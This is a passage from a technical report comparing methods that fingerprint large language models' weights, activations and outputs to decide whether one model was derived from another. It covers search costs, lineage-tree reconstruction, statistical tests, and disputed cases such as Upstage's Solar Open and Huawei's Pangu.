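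The amount of training after upcycling also makes a large difference. AWM's z-score was above 326 for the mixtures of experts made from Llama-2-7B, but 173 for Qwen1.5-MoE and 150 for MiniCPM-MoE. REEF's AUC for upcycled models was 0.508, about chance level.

### Continued training

Long training does the most to erase a weight fingerprint without anyone intending it. These are the z-scores of eight models that developers trained further on code or mathematics:

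| Derived model | Additional tokens | HuRef | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-7B | 500 billion | 39.5 | 269 |
| CodeGemma-2B | 500 billion | 29.0 | 198 |
| Code Llama 7B | 520 billion | 9.4 | 251 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 8.2 | 250 |
| Code Llama 70B | 520 billion | 3.4 | 241 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 700 billion | 1.0 | 183 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.5 trillion | 0.57 | 135 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 trillion | 0.28 | 178 |

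The number of training tokens is a poor predictor of how much a fingerprint weakens. CodeGemma-7B and Code Llama 7B had about the same amount of extra training, but HuRef's z-score was four times as high for CodeGemma. The size of each update, which developers set through the learning rate, also matters. Among the light fine-tunes in Tang and colleagues' test, the model trained on 1.8 billion tokens was closer to Llama-2-7B than the one trained on 5 million.

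HuRef scores fall quickly as training changes the weights, because each HuRef term is a product of four matrices, with the embeddings counted twice. If every matrix has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to its original after training and the changes are independent, the product's cosine is roughly 0.9⁴, or 0.66. At 0.5 per matrix, it is about 0.06. For Code Llama 7B, Tang and colleagues measured a weight cosine of 0.53 and a HuRef score of 0.02.

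AWM compares each query and key matrix separately, so the changes don't multiply. The choice of matrices may help too. Queries and keys determine which tokens the model attends to, while values and outputs determine what information it passes on. The SELF paper (Zhang et al.) argues that later training mostly changes facts and style, which should disturb queries and keys less.

For Qwen2.5-Coder, AWM's z-score of 135 corresponds to a similarity of about 38%, which is far below 100% but still 25 times the highest score of any unrelated pair. Other weight fingerprints can also remain useful after their scores fall by most of their value, because unrelated models score close to zero. Thakur and Khoury's signature gave Code Llama 7B only 0.336, but their seven unrelated models scored no more than 0.0004.

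Such training barely changes the scores from activation methods. TrFP scored 0.999 or higher for both Code Llama 7B and Llemma-7B, and REEF scored at least 0.995. This is probably because the new training builds on layers that already work, so the model still processes most inputs in much the same way. For REEF, though, these high scores are only modest evidence that the models are related, since unrelated pairs score as high as 0.96.

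Fingerprints based on a model's answers can fail after heavy further training. In the AttnDiff paper, Zhang and colleagues tested six descendants of Llama-2-7B with ProFLingo's prompts, which are meant to elicit chosen wrong answers. Vicuna gave the chosen answer to 52% of the prompts, Code Llama to 20% and Llemma to 14%. Models with no inherited weights scored 14% and 16% in another of the paper's tests, so the prompts no longer distinguished Code Llama and Llemma, the two heavily trained models, from unrelated ones. Comparing the spaces that the models' logits span worked better. Code Llama scored 0.78 and Llemma 0.64, while pairs without inherited weights scored at most 0.01.

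### Distillation into new weights

The students in LeaFBench's "distilled" category probably began as copies of the source model. The models' names support this. Shao and colleagues listed each of the seven under the model that became the student, regardless of the teacher. For example, they listed a Mistral-7B model under Mistral, although its name identifies its teacher as a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. They listed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B under Qwen2.5-14B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on text generated by its much larger R1 model.

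The category therefore tests fine-tuning on another model's output. Weight fingerprints survive this easily, with an AUC of 1.000 for both HuRef and the standard deviations. Query-only methods did badly, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.57, perhaps because the students had learned to answer like their teachers.

A weight fingerprint can't detect distillation if the student starts from random weights, because the student inherits none of the teacher's weights. In Thakur and Khoury's test on small GPT-2 models, distillation made student and teacher predict the same next token 1.4 percentage points more often, but the students still scored like unrelated models. Evidence of such distillation has to come from the student's behavior or from records of its training.

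FuseLLM-7B's developers trained a copy of Llama-2-7B to reproduce a blend of the output probabilities of Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA and MPT. The AttnDiff paper counts it as a merge of all three. The cosine similarity between its weights and those of Llama-2-7B was 0.9997, compared with 0.02 for OpenLLaMA and 0.00 for MPT, so it inherited weights only from Llama 2. AttnDiff gave the other two models scores of 0.80 and 0.79. The paper presents these as successful matches, but unrelated models averaged 0.75 on AttnDiff in Tang and colleagues' test, so the scores are weak evidence even that FuseLLM learned from those models.

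### Why papers disagree about the same method

Published scores for the same method can differ widely, even for the same pair of models. For HuRef on Code Llama 7B, Tang and colleagues report 0.02 and the AttnDiff paper reports 0.51, while the z-score from Zeng and colleagues implies about 0.23. Readers would draw opposite conclusions from the lowest and highest scores about whether the two models are related.

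Differences in implementation probably explain most of this. HuRef lets the examiner choose which layers to use and which text collection determines the rare tokens. Tang and colleagues used only the last two layers. The method also needs changes for newer models, where several query heads often share one key head and one value head, so the matrices HuRef multiplies no longer have compatible dimensions. Shao and colleagues solved this by copying the key and value heads until there were as many of each as there were query heads.

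The choice of unrelated models matters as much. In the AWM test, HuRef missed Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. LeaFBench includes the same mathematics model and the instruction-tuned version of the coding model, yet HuRef had an AUC of 1.000 with Qwen2.5-7B as the source. Both results can be right because the two tests compare HuRef scores with those of different unrelated models. The coding model's z-score of 0.57 in the AWM test corresponds to a HuRef score of about 2% or 4%. The AWM test compared that score with those of unrelated pairs from many families, some of which reached 12%. LeaFBench compares scores for one source at a time, so 4% is enough if the models unrelated to that source score lower.

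REEF's AUC also varied with the test set. With Llama-2-7B as the source model, it was 0.987 on the 69 models in the AttnDiff paper and 0.750 in LeaFBench.

High scores on derived models therefore prove very little. In Tang and colleagues' main test, AttnDiff had the highest average score on related pairs and TrFP the lowest, but only TrFP made no errors.

Z-scores account for how widely the scores of unrelated models vary. In the AWM test, REEF's unrelated scores vary so widely that even a perfect match has a z-score of only 1.96. But Zeng and colleagues report absolute z-scores, so readers can't tell whether a derived pair scored above or below the unrelated average. REEF's average absolute z-score of 0.78 for upcycled models looks like a weak signal, but its AUC of 0.508 is about the same as chance.

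The table below combines the results. "Strong" means the method separated all or nearly all derived models from unrelated ones, "partial" means it separated some, and "weak" means it separated few or none. "Unclear" means derived models scored high but many unrelated ones did too. A dash marks a combination these tests don't cover.

| Method | Quantization | Structured pruning | Merging | Upcycling | Heavy continued training |
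|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight cosine | Strong once unpacked | Weak | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| Standard deviations | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| HuRef | Strong, with one unexplained failure | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| AWM | — | Strong | — | Strong | Strong |
| Centered residual signature | Strong | Can't compare | Falls with the source's share | — | Strong on the one model tested |
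| REEF | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| AttnDiff | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | — | Unclear |
| TrFP | Strong | Strong | Strong | — | Strong |
| Query-only methods | Weak | — | Weak | — | Weak |

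## Finding the source among many known models and tracing descent

The comparisons so far start from two models, a suspect and one possible source. Often an examiner has only the suspect and a long list of models it could have come from. Comparing full weights with every model on the list takes a lot of storage and time, so it makes sense to search in two stages:

1. Compute a small fingerprint of every known model once and store it. Compute the same fingerprint for the suspect, and rank the known models by similarity.
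2. Fetch the weights of the few models at the top of the ranking, and compare each one with the suspect using a stricter method such as AWM or MDIR.

The ranking must keep the true source among its candidates, but a few wrong ones do little harm because the stricter comparison removes them. REEF can therefore be good enough for screening even though it is too weak to support an accusation.

### Storage

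Tang and colleagues calculated how much storage space several fingerprints take up for models of different sizes. The largest model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, has open weights and about a trillion parameters.

| Fingerprint | Llama-2-7B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, for the cosine | 26 GiB | 3.8 TiB |
| HuRef's terms | 384 MiB | 384 MiB |
| REEF | 3.1 MiB | 5.5 MiB |
| AttnDiff | 0.70 MiB | 2.7 MiB |
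| TrFP | 0.07 MiB | 0.14 MiB |
| CREF | 0.008 MiB | 0.008 MiB |

The top row assumes four bytes per weight, so storing the weights at 16 bits would halve it. HuRef's size is the same for every model because its matrices always compare 4,096 tokens with 4,096 tokens. Tang and colleagues kept three terms for each of two layers:

3 × 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 4 bytes = 402,653,184 bytes = 384 MiB

TrFP stores three numbers per layer for each of 200 inputs. At 4 bytes per number, Kimi K2's 61 layers require 61 × 200 × 3 × 4 = 146,400 bytes, or 0.14 MiB.

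CREF, the smallest fingerprint in the table, is a poor choice because it matched nearly every unrelated pair in Tang and colleagues' test. Yoon and colleagues' standard deviations are even smaller, at 512 bytes for a 32-layer model, and work much better, although they would fail to identify some pruned and heavily retrained models.

### Running time

Shao and colleagues timed eight methods on four models from the Qwen2.5-7B family, using two Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards.

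| Method | Seconds for four models |
|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 43.5 |
| REEF | 44.1 |
| HuRef | 49.8 |
| MET | 74.6 |
| LLMmap | 77.8 |
| Adapted TensorGuard | 109.5 |
| SEF | 1,113 |
| TRAP | 10,999 |

Searching for prompts takes most of TRAP's running time. An owner can reuse those prompts on any number of suspect models, but an examiner with thousands of possible sources would need a separate search for each.

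These times give a rough idea of how long it would take to fingerprint all of Hugging Face, which had 2.75 million model repositories in March 2026. At 12 seconds per model, about the rate for HuRef, it would take 33 million seconds, which is a little over a year on one such machine or about four days on a hundred. Many repositories hold smaller models, or models that don't process language, so the true figure could be quite different.

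Downloading the models would probably take longer than the calculations. A 14-gigabyte model takes 112 seconds to download at one gigabit per second. The examiner can avoid downloading exact duplicates by comparing hashes first. With the safetensors format that Wu and colleagues describe, software can also read a file's header and then fetch only the matrices it needs. For Llama-2-7B, HuRef needs only the embeddings and two layers, which are about 8% of the weights.

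Indexing only the base models reduces storage and computation the most. If 99.6% of the models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned, only about 11,000 are not. TrFP fingerprints for all of those would fit in 1.5 GiB, even if every one were as large as Kimi K2's, and HuRef's terms would take 4 TiB. AWM needs less than 30 seconds per comparison, so one graphics card could run the strict test against all 11,000 in under four days. Once the examiner knows the base model, they only have to search among its descendants. Compiling the list of base models is the hard part, because so many labels are missing or wrong. A longer list also produces more chance matches, so a match found by searching needs a higher score than one with a model the examiner already suspected.

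### Placing a model in a family

Some fingerprints are better at identifying a model's family than its exact source. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues use the steepness of each matrix's spectrum as such a fingerprint, which gives 224 numbers for a 32-layer model with seven matrices per layer. They assign a suspect model to the known base model with the most similar pattern across layers, measured by rank correlation. Without a list of base models, they use standard clustering algorithms to group similar models.

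*Who Built This Model?* sorts pairs into three groups: models with independent origins, models of different sizes from one series, and models with a shared base. For each matrix, it computes

*t*(*W*) = √tr(*W*ᵀ*W*)

which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This gives a curve across the layers for each type of matrix, and the score is the average correlation between two models' curves. On more than 110 pairs of models, the score separated the three groups more clearly than AWM, HuRef or the standard deviations did, and it distinguished shared-base pairs from same-series pairs without error.

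This fingerprint is very close to the standard deviations, however. Because weights average nearly zero, *t*(*W*) is almost exactly the standard deviation times a factor that is the same in every layer and so doesn't affect the correlation. *Who Built This Model?* differs mainly in using the three feed-forward matrices as well as the four attention matrices, and the feed-forward matrices probably account for the improvement. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues also found that feed-forward matrices differ more between independently trained models.

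For models that share a base, *Who Built This Model?* also compares the directions of the matrices' singular vectors. This reveals smaller differences, such as those in the training method or the amount of fine-tuning data.

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) uses a method borrowed from genetics to build family trees of models from their answers alone. It treats a prompt's context as a gene and the possible next tokens as its variants, then calculates a genetic distance between models from how often each one produces each variant.

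In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare models by the meaning of their whole answers. They send each model 600 prompts from six standard datasets and use a text-embedding model to turn every answer into a list of numbers. They join the 600 lists and multiply the result by a fixed random matrix to get a much shorter list, the model's "DNA". This random projection roughly preserves the distances between the models' original lists, and the length it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. The method works on models that can be reached only through an interface, and adding a new model doesn't change the others' DNA.

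Wu, Zhao and colleagues extracted DNA from 305 models. They then took 83 pairs that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs, and trained a classifier on 80% of them to tell the two groups apart. On the remaining pairs, the best version of the classifier was right 93% of the time, with an AUC of 0.992. The same classifier was right 74% of the time using PhyloLM's distances, and guessing that models from the same organization are related was right 59% of the time. Each test run had only about 33 pairs. The 305 models came from 153 organizations, so most of the random pairs were probably easy to recognize as unrelated.

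To draw a family tree, they use neighbor joining, an algorithm from biology that repeatedly joins the two branches that fit together best, given their distances from everything else. The tree roughly follows the order in which model families appeared, with Llama 2 before Llama 3, for example. But it is a tree of similar behavior, and reading it as a record of descent would be a mistake for several reasons:

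- Neighbor joining connects all the models, including families that share no weights.
- Every known model sits at the tip of a branch, so a base model appears beside its descendants rather than above them.
- The root goes at the midpoint of the longest path, which is right only if all branches change at about the same rate. Wu, Zhao and colleagues themselves conclude that Qwen and Gemma change faster than Llama.
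- Branch lengths don't measure how much training separates two models. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on just 10 examples moved its DNA by 0.69, and 10,000 examples moved it by 0.80.

### What SeedPrints recovers

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a fingerprinting method called SeedPrints that looks for traces of a model's random starting weights. An untrained transformer already favors some outputs over others, and which outputs it favors depends on the random seed. The paper claims that these preferences survive all later training.

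SeedPrints looks for signs that two models grew from the same starting weights. The examiner feeds each model many sequences of random vectors in place of real text, averages the outputs, and notes which positions have the highest values. Models with the same starting weights should have their highest values at the same positions. A match is a sign of shared starting weights, but it doesn't recover those weights or the seed. The method is consistent with Zhang and Goldstein's experiment with small models that shared a seed.

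SeedPrints preferably uses the final hidden state rather than the token scores, which makes it vulnerable to reordering of the residual stream. Reordering moves the favored positions, so the examiner would have to undo it first. Token scores don't have this problem because they keep their labels. With either input, SeedPrints can't determine the order of descent among a base model and its descendants, because they all have the same starting weights.

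### What distances between models can settle

Similarity scores also don't show which model came from the other. Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so a score of 0.99 between models A and B could mean that A came from B, that B came from A, or that both came from a third model.

A small example shows how far distances can take an examiner. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model separately on code and on medicine, then averages the two results. Two coordinates stand in for billions of weights and measure changes from the base. The base is at (0, 0), the code model at (6, 0), the medical model at (0, 8) and the merge at (3, 4). The two fine-tuning changes are at right angles, as is roughly true of real ones. The distances are:

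| | Base | Code | Medical | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Code | 6 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Medical | 8 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Merge | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If unrelated models are hundreds of units away, the distances show that these four are related. They also identify the merge, which is 5 units from both the code model and the medical model. Those two are 10 units apart, so the merge must lie exactly halfway between them. In a space with billions of dimensions, separate training runs would practically never produce a model at that midpoint.

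The distances don't show which model came first. The pairwise distances between the base, code and medical models are 6, 8 and 10. A developer could have produced the same distances by starting with the code model, training it into the "base" and then training that into the medical model.

Linking each model to its nearest neighbor makes things worse, because the merge is the nearest neighbor of all three others and would look like their common ancestor. When two parents' changes from the base are at right angles, the average of the parents is always equally far from the base and from each parent. It is also nearer to each parent than the base is, as long as neither change is more than about 1.7 times as long as the other.

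### Inferring direction from outliers

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, add a statistic that changes in one direction during training. Their method, MoTHer, uses kurtosis, which measures how many extreme values a set of numbers has. For a weight matrix with entries *w* and average μ, it is

mean of (*w* − μ)⁴ / (mean of (*w* − μ)²)²

Normally distributed numbers have a kurtosis of 3, and a few very large values can raise it a lot. Horwitz and colleagues found that the kurtosis of a model's weights rises during broad pretraining and falls during specialized fine-tuning. If one of two related models was fine-tuned from the other, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent.

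MoTHer has four steps:

1. Group the models into separate families by the distances between their weights.
2. Within each family, record the distance between every two models. If all were fine-tuned with adapters, use the rank of the difference between their matrices instead.
3. For each possible parent and child, add a penalty to the distance if their kurtosis is in the wrong order. The penalty is 0.3 times the average distance.
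4. Find the tree with the smallest total in which every model except the root has exactly one parent. A standard algorithm, Chu–Liu/Edmonds, does this exactly.

Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer mainly on image models that they had fine-tuned themselves, in sets of 105 models from five base models. It found the right parent for 94% of fully fine-tuned models and for between 96% and 100% of those fine-tuned with adapters. Accuracy was 79% on a deeper tree with 121 models and five levels. On five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it got one link wrong, making version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 instead of its sibling. Using one layer per model, MoTHer computed all distances among 10,000 models in five minutes on an ordinary processor and grouped the models in another four and a half.

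MoTHer did much worse on language models. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran it on 176 published models from 16 families in *Witness Overlap*. Kurtosis gave the right direction for 74% of parent–child pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and MoTHer found the base model in only 3 of the 16 families. For models trained with reinforcement learning or similar methods, the direction was right 53% of the time. Such training may not reduce outliers the way ordinary fine-tuning does. The examiner also has to specify whether each step was broad training or specialization, because the rule for direction reverses between the two.

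MoTHer assigns each model one parent, so it can't represent the merge in the example. In a separate experiment, Horwitz and colleagues identified both parents of merged image models without error, but those parents were unrelated base models, whose weights are easy to tell apart.

### Using a third model as a witness

Li and colleagues infer which of two models is the parent by using a third model from the same family, the witness. They take the weight differences from one model to each of the other two and compute the cosine between them. Different fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in different directions, so the cosine is close to zero when measured from the parent. It is higher when measured from a child, because the differences to the parent and to a sibling both include the reversal of the child's own fine-tuning.

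In the example, with the medical model as witness, the cosine is 0 at the base. At the code model, the directions are (−6, 0) to the base and (−6, 8) to the medical model, so the cosine is 36/(6 × 10) = 0.6. The cosine is lower at the base, so the method correctly identifies the base as the parent.

With one witness, the method correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of parent–child pairs in the 16 families. Averaging over all available witnesses raised that to 99.4%. The method found the base model in 15 families, and a variant that compares the main directions of change found it in all 16. The whole test took about eight hours on one graphics card.

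But the cosine at each corner of a triangle follows from the lengths of its sides, so this version of the method uses only distances. It infers the direction of descent by assuming that the model in the middle is the parent. If the code model had come first and the "base" had been derived from it, the method would still name the "base" as the parent, which would be wrong. The assumption suited the test because nearly all the models were listed as direct descendants of one base. Those listings came from the models' own descriptions, which often name the original base rather than the immediate parent. Horwitz and colleagues estimated that fewer than 165,000 of about 800,000 models on Hugging Face had a description naming the parent. Li and colleagues also put five chains of successive fine-tunes in the right order, but for that test they told the method which model was the base.

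The same cosines help distinguish sibling pairs from parent-child pairs. A parent and child have one low value and one high one, such as 0 and 0.6 above. Siblings have two high values, such as 0.6 and 0.8 for the code and medical models with the base as witness. Using a threshold learned from other families, Li and colleagues classified pairs with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each kind of pair) of 82%.

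The method can get the direction of descent wrong for a merge if the witness is one of the merge's parents. With the code model as witness, the cosine is 0.6 at the base and 0.28 at the merge, so the merge looks like the base's parent. Using a fine-tune that played no part in the merge as the witness would give the right answer. In Li and colleagues' tests on merges, one witness gave the right direction about 96% to 97% of the time. The method doesn't identify which models went into a merge.

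### Direction from training examples

Token probabilities give better evidence of which model came from which, because training raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and models derived from it keep much of that increase. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses this in TRACE-Edge, a method that needs token probabilities for chosen texts but no weights.

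For each possible fine-tuning task, the method measures how much the average log-probability of the task's examples rises from one model to another. A direct child should improve on one task and stay about the same on the rest, so the score for a possible parent is the largest gain minus the greater of the second-largest gain and the size of the largest loss.

Suppose a developer fine-tuned a base model on mathematics and then fine-tuned the result on translation:

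| Possible step | Gain on mathematics | Gain on translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model to translation model | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Base to translation model | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Translation model to mathematics model | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The true step from parent to child scores highest, a step that skips a generation scores low, and a backward step scores below zero. TRACE-Edge then finds the tree with the highest total score.

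Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 trees of seven or nine models each. It found the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples and 56% of the time with other examples of the same tasks. Naming the base as every model's parent would have been right 32% of the time. The method required knowing the base model and the full list of tasks in advance, and the trees contained no merges.

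The same problem was much easier with access to the weights. Linking models by the distance between their weights recovered every connection in all 25 trees. An examiner who knows which model is the base can then work out the direction of each link, because every link in a tree points away from the base.

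## Deciding whether a match proves derivation

An examiner can't interpret a similarity score without knowing how unrelated models score. The examiner therefore compares the source with a set of models known to be unrelated, called controls, and sets the threshold above all or nearly all of their scores.

If the controls resemble the suspect in every respect except descent, the suspect's rank among them gives a p-value. An unrelated suspect is then equally likely to have any rank among *n* controls, so it scores higher than all of them with probability 1/(*n* + 1). Outscoring all of 19 controls gives a p-value of 5%, and outscoring all of 99 gives 1%. This ignores how far the suspect's score is above the rest. Using that distance to get a smaller p-value requires an assumption about how often unrelated models get extreme scores.

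Finding suitable controls is hard because a suspect usually attracts attention by resembling the source. If the controls have other architectures, they may score low for that reason alone, and a threshold based on them will be too low for an unrelated model that shares the source's design. GhostSpec, for example, gave Llama-2-7B and the separately trained LLaMA-7B a score of 0.94. A shared tokenizer splits every test input the same way, and similar training data leads to similar activations, which is why REEF matches so many unrelated models. The controls should include models that share each of these features with the source, and the examiner should prune or quantize them as the suspect's developer did. The examiner also has to set the threshold before scoring the suspect.

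### Rare copies and common false matches

Even a good threshold can produce mostly false matches when copies are rare. HuRef detected 94.3% of derived models at a 1% false positive rate in Shao and colleagues' benchmark. Suppose an examiner runs it on a million models, of which 100 are copies of the source. At those rates, it will flag about 94 of the copies and about 10,000 of the other models, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models will be copies.

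| False positive rate | False matches | Share of flagged models that are copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 99% |

(The table generously assumes that HuRef would still find 94.3% of the copies at the stricter thresholds.)

The same result supports a much stronger conclusion when the examiner already had reason to suspect the model. At these rates, a match multiplies the odds of copying by 94.3. If other evidence puts the chance of copying at one in ten (odds of 1 to 9), a match raises it to 91%. That other evidence has to be independent of the score. A matching architecture, for instance, may both prompt the suspicion and cause the high score.

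The best chance match also gets better as a search gets larger. If unrelated scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of a million will be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 report from Unemployment Labs, allows for this in its search for the random seeds and hardware behind published models. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, so a chance match could reach about 8 standard deviations. The strongest evidence for each of the six main models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations.

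Published tests of fingerprints are far too small to establish a false positive rate of one in a million. If a method makes no errors on *n* independent unrelated pairs, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For the 90 unrelated pairs in the AWM test, that limit is 3.3%. Supporting a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million pairs with no errors.

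The 90 pairs also share models, so one unusual model affects nine of them. At most ten pairs can be chosen without repeating a model, and ten results with no false positives are compatible with a false positive rate as high as 26%. The actual upper limit on that rate is somewhere between 3.3% and 26%, depending on how strongly a model's scores vary together.

### Independence tests

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) avoid the shortage of controls by making their own. The hidden units of a feed-forward block are interchangeable before training, because the developer draws all their weights from the same distribution. Ordinary training then updates every unit by the same rule, so the training run was just as likely to produce the same model with its units in any other order.

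The reordering that defeats the weight cosine thus gives the examiner as many controls as needed, each with exactly the source's architecture, tokenizer and training data. In the simplest version of the test, the examiner:

1. computes the similarity between the source and the suspect;
2. shuffles the source's hidden units at random and computes it again, *T* times;
3. ranks the original similarity among the shuffled ones.

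If the models are unrelated, the original order is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffles. If it beats all *T* shuffles, the p-value is 1/(*T* + 1), so 99 shuffles can't give a p-value below 1%.

To get smaller p-values without millions of shuffles, Zhu and colleagues pair each hidden unit of one model with the most similar unit of the other, using the assignment method described earlier. They then check whether paired units have the same positions. If π(*i*) is the position of the unit paired with unit *i*, and each layer has *h* units, the rank correlation is

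*r* = 1 − 6 Σ(π(*i*) − *i*)² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

Suppose there are five units, and units 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 pair with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. Then the correlation is *r* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible pairings have a correlation at least that high, so the p-value is about 4%. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units per layer, so even a modest correlation is very unlikely to arise by chance. Because the units of each layer can be shuffled separately, the layers' p-values are independent, and the examiner can combine them with Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms.

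Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture. All 69 related pairs had p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small to store as an ordinary 64-bit number. Llama-2-7B's p-values against LLaMA-7B, Amber and OpenLLaMA were between 0.25 and 0.88. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama-2-70B.

They also built the hardest controls they could by training two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data with the same recipe, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the data. At four points in training, the test's p-values were between 0.12 and 0.82, as expected for unrelated models. Training stopped at 18 billion tokens, a small fraction of a normal run, but the test's validity is established by a proof and doesn't depend on this experiment.

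The proof makes two assumptions about how the source's developer trained it:

- The random start treated all hidden units in a block alike, as standard methods do.
- Training also treated them alike. The common optimizers meet this condition, but a learning rate that depended on a unit's position would not.

The published version also requires both models to have the same architecture. The proof assumes nothing about how the suspect model was made, so owners who know how they trained their own model can rely on the result without trusting a rival. If the rival shuffled the hidden units, the test would probably miss the copy but wouldn't produce a false accusation. MDIR's p-value, by contrast, depends on an assumption about what training does to unrelated models.

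For shuffled or differently shaped models, Zhu and colleagues rely on the two input matrices of a gated feed-forward block, gate and up. Anyone who reorders the block's units has to reorder both matrices in the same way. The examiner pairs the two models' units once by gate activations and once by up activations, then checks whether the pairings agree. No proof covers this version of the test, but on 141 unrelated pairs of models its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. This is evidence that ordinary values such as 0.01 are reliable, but 141 pairs are too few to show that a result of 10⁻²⁰ is as improbable as it looks.

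This version of the test can also trace single layers. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B with each of the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta made by pruning the larger model. They counted any p-value below 0.0001 as a match, so they could expect only about 0.09 false matches across the 896 comparisons. The test identified which layers Meta had kept.

As with MDIR, a tiny p-value rules out independent random initializations but doesn't show which model came first. Two models from the same company can share an initialization. Unemployment Labs found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, and suggests that it may simply be K3 with more training.

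### Disputes over real models

A Korean dispute in January 2026 shows the risk of claiming derivation without running the controls. Ko Seokhyun, who runs the company Sionic AI, claimed that a rival, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage had entered Solar Open in a government project that required teams to train their models from scratch. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko had compared the models' normalization gains and found similarities as high as 96.8%.

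Upstage held a live-streamed public session the next day and disclosed its training records. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, Upstage's chief executive argued that the gains were only about 0.0004% of the model and that their cosine similarity would be high for any two language models. Ko apologized a day later for publishing the claim before checking it further.

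Upstage was right about the cosine, because gains usually start at 1 and stay positive, so two lists of them point in roughly the same direction even when their individual values differ. For example, the gains (0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0) and (1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 1.1) have a cosine of 4.00/4.02, or 0.995. Subtracting each list's average leaves (−0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.1, 0.1). The cosine of those differences, known as the Pearson correlation, is 0 because the two lists vary in different positions.

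Ko's company then repeated its analysis with controls and withdrew its conclusion. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* compares the disputed pair with Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE and with INTELLECT-3, which its developers fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air:

| Pair | Cosine of gains | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM (disputed) | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi and Solar (unrelated) | 0.99 | 0.02 |
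| Phi and GLM (unrelated) | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM (derived) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The disputed models, Solar and GLM, had a lower cosine similarity than the unrelated ones. Ko could have noticed the problem without a third model, because layers at the same depth in Solar and GLM had an average cosine of 0.950, only slightly above the 0.940 for layers at different depths. If Solar's developers had started from GLM, the average for layers at the same depth should have been noticeably higher than for the others.

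The correlation of 0.01 doesn't by itself prove that Solar wasn't derived from GLM. Reordering the residual stream of an exact copy would shuffle its gains and bring their correlation with the original's close to zero. Sionic AI agrees that the gains alone can't show whether one model was derived from another. Upstage's training records were better evidence because they showed where the weights came from. Ko also claimed that Upstage had reused GLM's training code. Upstage denied this, and reused code wouldn't make Solar a derived model in any case.

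Another entrant in the same project failed this kind of check. Developers compared the vision encoder in Naver Cloud's model, the part that processes images, with the one in Alibaba's Qwen. *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* reports a cosine similarity above 99.5% and a Pearson correlation above 98.9%, so the match remained after the averages were subtracted. Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project* reports that Naver acknowledged using Qwen's encoder. The government required teams to reinitialize and retrain any open-source weights and, according to Asia Business Daily, ruled that Naver had not done so. The dispute was over whether one borrowed part should disqualify the whole model, since nobody contested the match.

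The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE is harder to judge. In July 2025, Yoon and colleagues claimed that Huawei had upcycled it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Their standard-deviation curves for the two models had correlations of 0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for attention outputs, averaging 0.927. The feed-forward curves also looked alike.

Huawei denied the next day that one of its Pangu models was copied from Alibaba's. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had an innovative architecture, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Huawei acknowledged using other open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

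The correlation of 0.927 justifies suspicion but doesn't prove descent. Yoon and colleagues compared only twelve models, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, so 0.927 is barely above what a shared training recipe can produce. Each curve also has just one number per layer, and neighboring layers tend to have similar numbers, which makes a high correlation by chance more likely.

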